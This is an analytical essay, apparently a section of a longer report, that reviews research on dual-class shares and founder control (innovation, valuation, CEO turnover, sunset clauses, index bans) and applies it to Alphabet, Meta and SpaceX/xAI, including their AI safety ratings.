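Studies also disagree about timing. Kim and colleagues find that the gain in citations grows for at least a decade, while Baran and colleagues find that the benefit is gone by then. Adams and Ferreira report that a 2019 version of Kim and colleagues' project, by Kim and Michaely, found that innovation got worse at dual-class companies as they aged. A change in the data may explain the reversal. A widely used patent database leaves out many dual-class companies' patents because it drops any that match more than one class of stock, and the 2026 version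 fills the gap from another source. This correction looks sensible, but the reversal between versions is a reason for some caution about the result.

The switches also provide little evidence about founders like those of Meta or Snap. Many companies adopted two share classes during the takeover battles of the 1980s, and since 1994 US exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. Founders who list with two classes rarely give them up. Adams and Ferreira cite work by Field and Lowry in which only 6% of dual-class companies, excluding spin-offs, switched to one class within five years of listing. Recent founder-led technology companies have therefore produced few switches to study.

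### A rule change that companies did not choose

In the 1980s, US stock exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission changed the rules on which listed companies could adopt dual-class shares. The New York Stock Exchange, which had been the strictest, relaxed its policy, while Nasdaq and the American Stock Exchange tightened theirs. *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2025) uses these changes to compare companies that had no say in them. It matches companies on the two tightening exchanges with New York companies of similar market value and growth prospects, and follows both groups until 1990.

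Companies that lost the option of dual-class shares cut research spending by about 12.5% relative to the New York companies and also patented less. The exchanges made the decision, so a founder's bargaining power can't explain the gap. This is the most direct evidence that the freedom to use dual-class shares raises research *spending*, as opposed to patents.

The effect is suspiciously large, though. By Kim and colleagues' count, only about 7% of listed companies had two classes of shares even in the early 1990s. If the new rules stopped another 7% from adopting them, and all of those companies ended their research, average research spending would fall by about 7%, unless these companies did far more research than most. The two groups probably differed in some other way, such as the research-heavy companies on Nasdaq having a harder few years.

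The New York companies are also an imperfect comparison group, because their exchange was giving them more freedom to adopt dual-class shares. If that freedom raises research spending, the gap overstates what the other companies lost. Lel and colleagues start their "after" period in 1984, but Kim and colleagues treat companies on Nasdaq and the American exchange as still free to switch until September 1986, so the ban may have had little effect in the first years of that period. Lel and colleagues also consider whether evidence from the 1980s applies to companies listing now, and think it does.

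### Leading a company and controlling it

Studies of dual-class shares and studies of founder chief executives cover rather different companies, because a founder can run a company without controlling the votes, or control the votes while someone else runs it. Adams and Ferreira report that Field and Lowry looked at dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017 and found that only about a third had a founder as chief executive or chair. The chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of the listings.

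The best-known evidence on founders' investment decisions concerns founders who serve as chief executive. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) studied 2,327 large listed US companies from 1992 to 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive for at least part of the period. Founders spent more on research than their successors at the same company, by about 1.2% of assets. The average was 5.3%, so this was roughly 22% more. Founders also spent about 38% more on buildings and equipment.

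Comparing leaders within the same company controls for permanent differences between companies, but founders don't leave at random. Many may step down as the company's fastest growth is ending, when research budgets might shrink no matter who is in charge.

Fahlenbrach therefore tried another method. He predicted which companies still had a founder in charge from two facts that shouldn't affect current research: whether the company was named after its founder when it listed, and whether it was founded before 1940, in which case the founder was almost certainly dead. This raised the estimated effect to 5.4% of assets, which is hard to believe because it would roughly double the average company's research spending. Adams and Ferreira object to the use of company names in a similar test of dual-class shares, because a founder's name often means the family is still involved, which can itself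 affect the business.

In two of Fahlenbrach's three comparisons, companies whose chief executive owned more of the stock spent slightly less on research, after allowing for whether that person was a founder. In the third, there was no clear relationship. This gives no support to the idea that founders spend more because they have more votes, though owning stock isn't the same as holding super-voting shares.

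Sudden deaths of chief executives offer a cleaner test of leadership, because their timing is unrelated to a company's prospects. Lee, Kim and Bae (2020), in *Founder CEOs and innovation*, studied listed US companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. When a professional manager replaced a founder, the company's citation-weighted patents fell by 43.8%, even after allowing for research spending. Founder-led companies had more patents of both the highest and the lowest quality, which suggests they took more risks. Inventors also tended to leave after the founder was gone, much as they do after a company goes public.

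Lee and colleagues, unlike Fahlenbrach, found no evidence that founders spend more on research. Their sample is different, but their method deals better with founders who leave as growth slows, so I put less weight on the 22% figure than on the fall in patents. Kim and Koo (2018), in *Are Founder CEOs Effective Innovators?*, also found more patent citations under founders at large and mid-sized US companies from 1994 to 2008, but they had no event like a sudden death to separate the founder's effect from the company's.

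Even sudden deaths are a limited test, because a company that loses its leader overnight may do badly for a few years whoever that leader was. Chief executives also vary widely. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, 2024) found that some deaths raised the company's value and others lowered it, so an average across founders is a poor guide to any one of them.

The large drop in patents after a founder dies also can't be used to estimate the effect of super-voting shares, because the founder's family may inherit those shares and keep control under a new chief executive. If founders contribute mainly through their own work and judgement, extra votes help mostly by keeping them in the job, and the tenure figures showed that founders stay only slightly more often at dual-class companies.

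### What research spending and patents leave out

Higher spending can reflect patience, or it can reflect the fact that nobody can force a company to cut back. Kim and colleagues looked at companies with very weak sales growth, where cutting back often makes sense. Single-class companies invested less when their market value indicated weaker prospects. Dual-class companies that had been listed for more than 12 years hardly adjusted their investment, while more recently listed ones behaved much like single-class companies. The test is imperfect because a company's voting rules can also affect its market value, which Kim and colleagues use to measure its prospects. Still, some of the steady investment at older founder-controlled companies may reflect reluctance to shrink.

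Patent counts avoid part of this problem because they measure results, but they don't show how much a company spent. Kim et al. and Lee et al. both adjust for research spending, so they measure how much companies got out of a given budget. The evidence that protected founders are better at producing patents is stronger than the evidence that they spend more on research. Patent counts also miss inventions that companies keep secret or give away, which matters a lot in software.

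Companies expect to profit from research spending and from patents, whose purpose is to let owners stop others from using their inventions for free. A shareholder who was patient enough would want the company to make these investments. None of these researchers measured spending that mainly protects people outside the company, such as a chemical manufacturer's spending on leak prevention beyond what the law requires. Some of that spending may be included in research budgets, but the totals don't separate it from work on new products.

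## Does founder control protect poor management?

Shareholders cannot fire a founder who holds most of the votes, even one who runs the company badly. If this does a lot of harm, investors should pay less for dual-class companies than for similar companies with equal votes. Most researchers check this with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets. If a company's assets cost $100 million and its shares and debt are together worth $150 million, its Q is 1.5.

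A high Q means investors expect managers to make more from the company's assets than the assets cost. Researchers usually take the cost from the company's accounts, which leave out most past research spending. Software companies therefore tend to have a high Q whether or not their managers are good, so a useful comparison has to be between companies in the same industry.

### Company value and insiders' stakes

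*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) compared the value of US dual-class companies with the stock and votes that insiders held. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the stock, and less when insiders held more of the votes. Bebchuk and colleagues' model predicts this, because a controller with a small stake loses little from a bad decision.

Weak companies might also end up with this ownership pattern for some other reason. Gompers and colleagues therefore predicted each company's share structure from facts about it at listing, such as whether it was named after a person. According to Adams and Ferreira, the effect of votes then almost disappeared, while the effect of stock mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt this method, partly because a founder's continued presence can affect a company's value directly. But they note that only the benefit of a larger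 stake held up under every method in the study.

The most useful comparison is among the roughly 40% of dual-class companies where insiders had most of the votes but less than half of the stock. Because insiders had secure control at all of these companies, differences in value were more likely to come from the size of their stake. Companies with larger insider stakes were again worth more, although the result was statistically reliable in only three of five versions of the test. This suggests that the main problem with super-voting shares is that they let founders keep control while owning too little stock.

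### What controllers do with the money

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) used the same list to study how value gets lost. For each company, it divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the stock. This ratio is 1 when all shares have equal votes, and it averaged 2.2 at the dual-class companies. The table shows what changed when the ratio was one standard deviation higher, which is about 2 in the analyses of cash and pay and about 1.5 in those of acquisitions and capital spending.

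| Outcome, 1995–2003 | Change with a higher ratio |
|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's yearly pay | $1.05 million higher |
| Share-price reaction to an acquisition, over five days | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 27 cents lower |

The difference in pay is large for chief executives, whose median pay was $1.7 million, but small for shareholders in a billion-dollar company. Acquisitions and capital spending can cost shareholders far more. The average acquisition by a dual-class company in the sample raised the buyer's share price by 1.4%, but deals were worse at companies where insiders had many votes and little stock.

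These companies also seemed less willing to back out of acquisitions. Among the quarter that investors liked least, Masulis and colleagues estimated a 9.3% chance of withdrawal for companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% for those with the highest. Companies withdrew from only 24 of the 434 deals, so these estimates depend on very few cases.

The capital spending estimates imply that an extra dollar of spending added about 58 cents to shareholders' wealth at a ratio of 2, and nothing at a ratio of about 5. A founder with ten-vote shares and a bare majority of the votes can have a ratio of 5.5. Few companies in the sample had ratios that high, so the estimates are at best a rough guide for such founders.

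Bad managers might also seek more votes and less stock because they expect to do badly. Masulis and colleagues found similar results after allowing for past profits, but admit that they cannot rule out every explanation of this kind. Adams and Ferreira note that the ratio of insiders' votes to their stock rises both when they have more votes and when they own less stock, so these results cannot separate the two effects. The family and media businesses that dominated the dual-class group at the time may behave differently from founder-led technology companies.

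### Are failing chief executives harder to remove?

Older and newer studies differ on whether dual-class companies keep bad chief executives longer. Adams and Ferreira describe work by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter on 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998. In this sample, dual-class companies replaced their chief executives slightly less often, and poor profits had less influence on the decision, as would be expected if managers were entrenched.

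Aran, Broughman and Pollman studied 79 dual-class companies, mostly backed by venture capital, that listed between 2002 and 2020. They compared each with two similar single-class companies. At the dual-class companies, the median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing, compared with 4.4 years at the others, but takeovers explained the whole gap. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. Excluding takeovers, about 7% of chief executives left each year in both groups. Poor performance accounted for an estimated 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

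Adams and Ferreira reach a similar result with a larger sample and a method that accounts for chief executives still in office. They estimate that in the ten years after listing, a chief executive serves an average of 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 at a single-class one, and that the difference for founders is seven weeks.

Founder-controlled technology companies replace chief executives who perform badly, but they had half as many takeovers as single-class companies, and takeovers also remove bad managers. Share prices rose when a chief executive left a dual-class company outside a takeover, but not when one left a single-class company, possibly because investors thought the dual-class executives had stayed too long. A founder who steps down as chief executive can also keep voting control.

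### The premium that fades

Comparing all dual-class companies with all single-class ones can hide changes over time. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) studied US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. In the full sample, dual-class companies had a lower average Q from the start, but they were also larger and older at listing and worked in different industries. The researchers therefore paired 563 of them with single-class companies of similar size and profits in the same industry that had listed within two years of them.

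In these pairs, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20 at the end of the year they listed, compared with 2.81 for their partners, a premium of about 14%. The premium disappeared after about five years, and from the seventh year the dual-class companies were worth less. After adjusting for other differences, Cremers and colleagues estimate that the dual-class companies' Q was 0.23 lower from the ninth year onward. In two of three further checks, the discount did not appear until the ninth year, so the seven-year turning point is approximate.

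Young founders accounted for the early premium. Dual-class companies run by founders aged 49 or under had a Q about 0.57 higher over the first six years than single-class companies without a founder in a top job. Neither older founders with super-voting shares nor founders at single-class companies brought a reliable premium. This fits Goshen and Hamdani's case for letting founders pursue a vision that outsiders cannot judge, but the companies with young founders also lost the most value later.

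The later losses may come from the widening gap between insiders' votes and their ownership. On average, insiders' share of the stock fell from 44% to about 34% in the eight years after listing, while the gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. Relative to single-class companies, Q fell by about 0.5 at dual-class companies where the gap had grown and by about 0.2 at the others, though the smaller fall could have been chance.

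Founders may also become less suited to the job as a company grows, however many votes they hold. Cremers and colleagues' estimates imply that, seven to eight years after listing, Q was 0.37 lower at founder-led dual-class companies and 0.57 lower at founder-led single-class companies than at single-class companies without a founder in charge. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but they give no sign that extra votes had left founder-led companies worse off by then. Q fell further at the dual-class companies mainly because it had started higher.

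A third explanation is that investors were too excited about some companies when they listed, which let the founders demand both a high price and extra votes. The premium would then fade as the excitement did. Cremers and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. Kim and Michaely (2018) tested it in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, an early version of Kim and colleagues' project, by pairing companies that had the same Q at listing. The dual-class companies still lost more value as they aged, so a high starting price can't fully explain the decline.

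Kim and Michaely found that profit margins and output per worker also worsened more at ageing dual-class companies than at single-class ones. This suggests that the businesses themselves, and not only their share prices, were doing worse. The 2026 version reversed the project's earlier finding on patents because of missing patent records, which would not affect profits or share prices.

### What happens when the votes change

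Share price changes on the day a company announces new voting rules show what investors think the votes are worth. In Kim and Michaely's data, prices rose 3.5% when companies listed for less than 12 years adopted two share classes, and the change was 4.6 percentage points lower at older companies. When older dual-class companies announced a return to equal votes, prices rose 4.4%. Adams and Ferreira report no gain at younger companies in the 2019 version.

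Smart and colleagues, however, found a price gain of 5% to 6% at 37 companies that returned to equal votes within five years of listing. This does not fit the idea that special votes help young companies. In both studies, insiders chose whether and when to give up their special votes, and may have done so when they had the most to gain. The price rises therefore don't show what would happen if a regulator forced every company to switch.

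Adams and Ferreira describe research by Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof on Belgium in the 1930s, when dual-class companies made up half the value of the stock market. The exchange first tried to shame these companies by printing asterisks beside their names, and parliament abolished the dual-class structure in 1934. At companies that had adopted unequal votes some time after their founding, share prices fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when parliament abolished the structure. At companies that had been dual-class from the start, share prices didn't react to the asterisks and fell slightly on the abolition.

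Founders who start with unequal votes may therefore use them differently from owners who add them later. Adams and Ferreira warn that late adopters in Belgium differ from old companies elsewhere. They also note that a single law affects every company's shares at once, so it is easy to mistake a general market movement for an effect of the law.

### Why buyers can still do well

Investors in dual-class technology companies have done well on average. Ritter calculated three-year returns for companies that went public between 1980 and 2024, starting from the end of the first day of trading. He compared them with the returns of established companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio.

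| Type of company | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar stocks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 |

Outside technology, share structure made little difference. Among technology companies, part of the gap between dual-class and single-class companies may come from when they went public. Nearly half of the dual-class companies went public in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. A fifth of the single-class companies went public in 1999 or 2000, near the peak of the internet bubble, compared with 13% of the dual-class ones. Comparing each company with similar stocks removes the effect of general market movements, but it may not fully account for the collapse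 of young internet companies. A few huge successes can also raise an average of 309 companies.

A good return does not show that a company is well run. Suppose a well-run company would pay $10 a share every year. Investors who want a 10% return would pay $100 a share. If they expect the founder to waste $2 of the $10 each year, they will pay only $80, and the remaining $8 still gives them 10%. The founder bears the cost by getting $80 instead of $100 for each share sold at listing. If the founder then wastes only $1 a year, the shares rise to $90 and investors beat the market, although the company is still worth less than it could be.

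The evidence from the 1990s fits this explanation. Smart and colleagues found that dual-class companies sold for less relative to their earnings at listing and in each of the next five years, but their shareholders earned normal returns. Gompers and colleagues also found no unusual returns on dual-class shares. A 2020 review of a range of US studies on the CLS Blue Sky Blog likewise found lower valuations at dual-class companies, but better operating performance and returns at least as high. The review's findings suggest that investors may be marking these companies down too much.

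A low starting price doesn't explain Ritter's technology result as well. Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies with young founders listed at a premium, so buyers did not get a discount for bad governance. More likely, investors underestimated how well these companies would do. Ritter's three-year period also ends well before the discount appears in the paired companies. Investors who buy in the tenth year can pay a lower price to allow for a founder's small stake, but those who bought at listing may not have expected the founder to sell so much.

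### End dates and index bans

In February 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called for an end to permanent dual-class structures. Morrison (2018), in *SEC Commissioner Jackson*, reports that Jackson accepted their benefits early in a company's life. He objected that investors put their trust in a particular founder, whose votes can later pass to heirs. By his count, almost half of recent dual-class listings had set no time limit, according to Governance Intelligence's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018).

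Jackson also compared companies whose special votes last forever with companies whose special votes expire. Any such comparison is hard to interpret because founders decide whether to accept an expiry date. Those who accept one may be confident of keeping investors' support, or may have been too weak to refuse.

Bebchuk and Kastiel, like Jackson, want a time-based sunset clause. A set number of years after listing, shareholders other than the controller would vote on whether to keep the shares with extra voting rights. If they voted no, every share would have one vote. Cremers and colleagues think the vote should come no sooner than the seventh year. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in 2018 to require a limit of seven years or less.

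Few companies set such a time limit themselves. Kim and Michaely found that about two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset clause, but only 6.4% had one based on time. One was the review site Yelp, which listed in 2012 with a seven-year limit. Most of the other clauses take effect when insiders sell or transfer their shares, which they can avoid doing. Anthropic's founder share has no fixed end date either. Lichtenberg reports that it ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days.

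Founders object that a fixed end date brings back short-term pressure. Suppose shareholders will vote in year seven, and in year four the founder is considering a project that costs 100 now and returns 160 five years later. The project will still be losing money when shareholders vote. A founder who wants to win has a reason to choose something that pays off sooner, so the protection starts to weaken years before it ends. Kim and colleagues found that the gain in patent citations grows for at least a decade after companies adopt two share classes, which gives this objection some weight.

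A vote is easier on the founder than automatic expiry, because investors who trust the founder can extend the founder's control. Kim and Michaely suggest holding a vote about every seven years. But the founder still has to persuade people who cannot fully judge the project. Adams and Ferreira warn that a strict rule might also lead founders to sell less stock to the public or stay private longer.

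Other critics see dual-class shares as a reaction to investors' growing power. *Why Dual-Class Stock* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), a reply to Jackson and his fellow commissioner Kara Stein, links the spread of these shares to changes in corporate governance since the 1980s, including the changing role of institutional investors. If that is right, banning the shares without changing how those investors behave would leave founders with the problem they were trying to avoid.

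Index providers tried to discourage dual-class shares without a change in the law. Many funds buy whatever is in a stock index, so a company left out loses many automatic buyers. Cohen Milstein's *Placing Limits on Dual Class Stock* describes how three major providers began taking steps in the summer of 2017 to remove dual-class companies from their indexes or give them less weight. These rules could also keep ordinary savers from owning part of some of the world's most important businesses. S&P Dow Jones later dropped its ban.

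The index rules had little visible effect on founders' choices, apparently because founders with eager buyers could do without some index funds. In Ritter's count, 43% of technology companies that listed in 2017 had dual-class shares. The figure fell to 36% in 2018 and 35% in 2019, then rose to 41% in 2020 and 46% in 2021.

Limiting the wedge, which Bebchuk and Kastiel have also discussed, would deal more directly with founders who own too little. One way is to raise the ownership floors that some charters already set, so that a founder keeps the special votes only while owning at least, say, 15% of the stock. Control would not end on a fixed date, and the founder would still share the losses from bad decisions. But a company that needed to raise a lot of money could push its founder below the floor by issuing new shares. The rule would also keep founders' wealth tied up in one business,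 which Bauguess and colleagues think made some controlling owners too cautious.

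## What Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX did with founder control

Three of the companies that build frontier AI (models close to the best available) have founders who can outvote all other shareholders combined. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026. Large studies of dual-class companies average over hundreds of businesses, most of them much smaller than these three, so they can't show what a particular founder did with that control.

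### Alphabet's speculative research

When Google filed to go public in 2004, Page and Brin promised its future shareholders in a letter that they would sacrifice short-term results whenever this served shareholders in the long run. They refused to forecast quarterly earnings and wrote that a management team distracted by short-term targets was "as pointless as a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour". They also warned that new shareholders would have little influence over strategy.

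Page and Brin said they would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. Such a project is worth $100 million on average, ignoring the time it takes to earn the money, so it is well worth funding for $50 million. But nine out of ten would earn nothing, so investors who judged the company by results would mostly see failures.

Alphabet's two founders gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but still have just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

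Since 2015, Alphabet has reported its speculative businesses separately under the name Other Bets. Their operating losses grew from $3.6 billion in 2015 to $6.1 billion in 2022. Alphabet spent some of the money on Waymo, a robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It also funded internet balloons and electricity-generating kites, both of which it abandoned.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, but its income came from other parts of Alphabet, so the profit is weak evidence of what outside customers would have paid. DeepMind's scientific results are easier to judge, since two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts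 the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Alphabet merged the laboratory with Google's other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models.

Investors tolerated all this while Google's advertising business grew quickly, and complained when growth slowed. In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI, which owned about $6 billion of Alphabet stock, wrote to the company that it had too many employees and should sharply reduce its losses on Other Bets, singling out Waymo. Two months later Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs, about 6% of its staff, but it kept funding Waymo.

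### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted protection from Alphabet. When they sold the laboratory, Google promised them an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI.

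In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended talks about DeepMind's independence without granting it. Business Insider reported that senior Google executives would make up most of the board overseeing the ethics of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because Alphabet owned the laboratory and supplied its income. Their main threat was that they and their researchers would leave. Page and Brin's votes protected DeepMind's budget from investors like TCI, but did not protect DeepMind from Alphabet's management.

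The ban on military use did not last either. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, lists Google DeepMind among the developers that once banned military applications but reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a model's release unless top executives agreed. An independent board might have had that power, though it would still have needed Alphabet's money.

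### Meta's metaverse and the cuts of 2022

Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta's stock in 2025 but held about 61% of the votes. His early decisions are a good argument for founder control. In 2012 he bought Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion. He was also moving Facebook's business from computers to phones that year, while its shares lost more than half their value in the months after its listing. Both decisions turned out very well for shareholders.

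Zuckerberg's next big project was the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Meta's Reality Labs division makes the headsets and related products such as smart glasses. Meta began reporting the division's losses separately in 2021, the year it changed its name from Facebook.

| Year | Reality Labs operating loss | Meta's capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
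| 2022 | $13.7 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $39.2 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | $72.2 billion |

The losses total about $77 billion. Zuckerberg, with 13% of the stock, bore about $10 billion, and other shareholders bore the other $67 billion.

Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Spending on the metaverse was only one reason. The company was also losing advertising revenue to Apple's new privacy rules and users' time to TikTok. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter asking Zuckerberg to cut Meta's staff costs by 20%, reduce capital spending by at least $5 billion a year, and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year.

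Gerstner had no way to force any of this on Zuckerberg. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes from outside shareholders had backed a proposal for an independent chair, but it had failed. Yet in November 2022 Meta cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of its staff, and the following March it announced another 10,000 cuts. In 2023 its capital spending fell and its shares almost tripled.

Meta pays many of its employees partly in stock, so a collapse in the share price makes them harder to keep. The collapse also cost Zuckerberg most of his fortune. Voting control does not protect a founder from either pressure. But Zuckerberg may simply have changed his mind. He told employees he had hired too many people because he expected the pandemic's growth in online business to continue.

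Zuckerberg did not give way on the metaverse. Reality Labs' losses rose in each of the next three years, to almost four times Gerstner's limit. Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff only in January 2026, after Zuckerberg had moved on to AI. In this case, the falling share price changed how efficiently he ran the company more than what he was trying to build.

In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new "superintelligence" group, and nearly doubled capital spending. In September Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. A chief executive whom shareholders could remove would be unlikely to say this in public. In October Meta's shares fell 11% in a day after the company said capital spending would rise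 much further in 2026.

Meta's safety teams did less well. While cutting costs in 2022, the company closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms from new products. In 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. Meta has since published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with describing its risks in more detail and rewarding outsiders who find dangerous flaws. The institute's reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which they think undermines its whistleblowing policy.

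### SpaceX's stronger lock

Musk has more secure control than Page, Brin or Zuckerberg. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, *S-1/A#2*, he held about 42% of the stock but 82.4% of the votes after the June 2026 listing. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders also elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote for as long as any Class B share exists.

This separate vote matters if Musk ever sells shares. He needs only a majority of the Class B shares to choose most of SpaceX's board, not the usual 9.1% of all the stock. According to National Law Review, he holds 93.6% of the Class B shares. The other 6.4% is less than 0.4 billion of the company's more than 12 billion shares. If those holders kept their shares, Musk could sell down to about 3% of the company and still choose most of the directors.

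Only Class B holders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chair. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which a group of fund overseers pointed out that Musk can therefore lose his job only if he votes against himself. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk calling the provision "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's could in theory dismiss Zuckerberg, who would then have to replace them.

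SpaceX also closed off most lawsuits, which super-voting shares alone do not do. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum holding for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX chose the highest minimum allowed, 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must also own 3%, have held it for six months, and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes.

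Shareholders cannot combine their claims in a class action either. Someone who has lost $5,000 is unlikely to hire a lawyer alone, so this rule stops most small investors from suing. Under the prospectus, cases go first to a Texas business court, and to arbitration only if another court refuses to transfer a case there, though some press accounts described arbitration as compulsory for every dispute. The ban on class actions applies in both the Texas court and arbitration. SpaceX warned investors that judges might refuse to enforce some of these rules.

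The Council of Institutional Investors, in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked Musk to give all SpaceX shares equal votes or, failing that, to limit unequal votes to seven years. It accepted that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value" but said its concern was accountability. *‘Novel and extreme’* (Grice, 2026) reports that public funds in New York and California described the structure in those words, and that the Danish fund Akademiker Pension refused to invest because of both the governance and the price. SpaceX still raised $75 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026).

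### Rockets, satellites and xAI

Of the three companies, SpaceX has made the most impressive long bets. Musk founded it in 2002, and it first reached orbit in 2008 and first landed a booster in 2015. By March 2026 it had launched about 650 rockets, more than 540 of them with reused boosters. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, began serving customers in 2020, and the connectivity business that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The next bet is Starship, a fully reusable rocket. SpaceX spent $3 billion on research for it in 2025. When SpaceX listed, Starship had made 12 test flights but had not yet carried a paying customer's cargo to orbit.

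SpaceX stayed private for 24 years, so public shareholders had no part in any of this. The company's success is evidence that patient owners can finance hard engineering, and Musk's control probably helped. But SpaceX has been listed only since June, which is too short a time to show whether super-voting shares protect a listed company from stock market pressure.

The xAI merger is a better example of what a controlling founder can do with other people's money. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a transaction between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both buyer and seller. In such a deal, the controller gains if the price favours the company in which he owns the larger share. xAI had earlier given up its legal status as a public benefit corporation and bought Musk's social network X in 2025.

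In 2025 the combined AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It accounted for $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending. Without it, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion instead of an operating loss of $2.6 billion. Investors who wanted a stake in the rocket and satellite businesses had to take one in the AI business too.

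SpaceX's shares reached $211 within days of the listing, then fell by about half by early August, partly because of worries about capital spending (Fortune, 2026). The company had just reported spending $18.4 billion in three months, $15.8 billion of it on AI. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $2.8 billion for the next quarter and AI revenue of $7.6 billion, up from $2.6 billion three months earlier.

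That AI revenue includes rent from Anthropic and Google for SpaceX's computers, so it is better evidence of demand for data centres than of demand for Grok, SpaceX's own AI model. Musk's spending could pay off even if Grok doesn't beat its rivals, but half a year of results isn't enough to tell whether it will.

Some of the harm falls on people who own no shares. Sulaeman (2026) argues in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* that SpaceX speeds up AI training by using fossil fuels and leaves communities near its data centres to deal with the damage. Several groups have threatened or brought lawsuits accusing it of running gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX says it has since obtained the permits.

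### How the three developers rate on safety

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of seven experts to grade AI developers twice a year. In the latest edition, from July 2026, the panel used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the grades, with Anthropic and OpenAI included for comparison. An overall score of 4.0 corresponds to an A and 0 to an F.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
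|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D- | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | D- | F | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- | D | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | F | F | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | F | B | C |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | D | B+ | B- |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI's framework sets danger thresholds, but no procedure connects them to decisions about whether to release a model.

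These grades are expert opinions based partly on what companies publish or disclose in a survey, so a secretive company will get a lower grade than an open one with the same practices. Small differences mean little, but the gap between Google DeepMind and xAI is too large to dismiss.

Voting control doesn't explain the gap, because founders have strong control at all three companies. It doesn't explain the recent changes either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Over the next half-year xAI's score fell by almost half and Meta's rose slightly, though both founders stayed in control. The evidence behind these scores predates SpaceX's listing, so pressure from its new public shareholders can't have caused xAI's fall.

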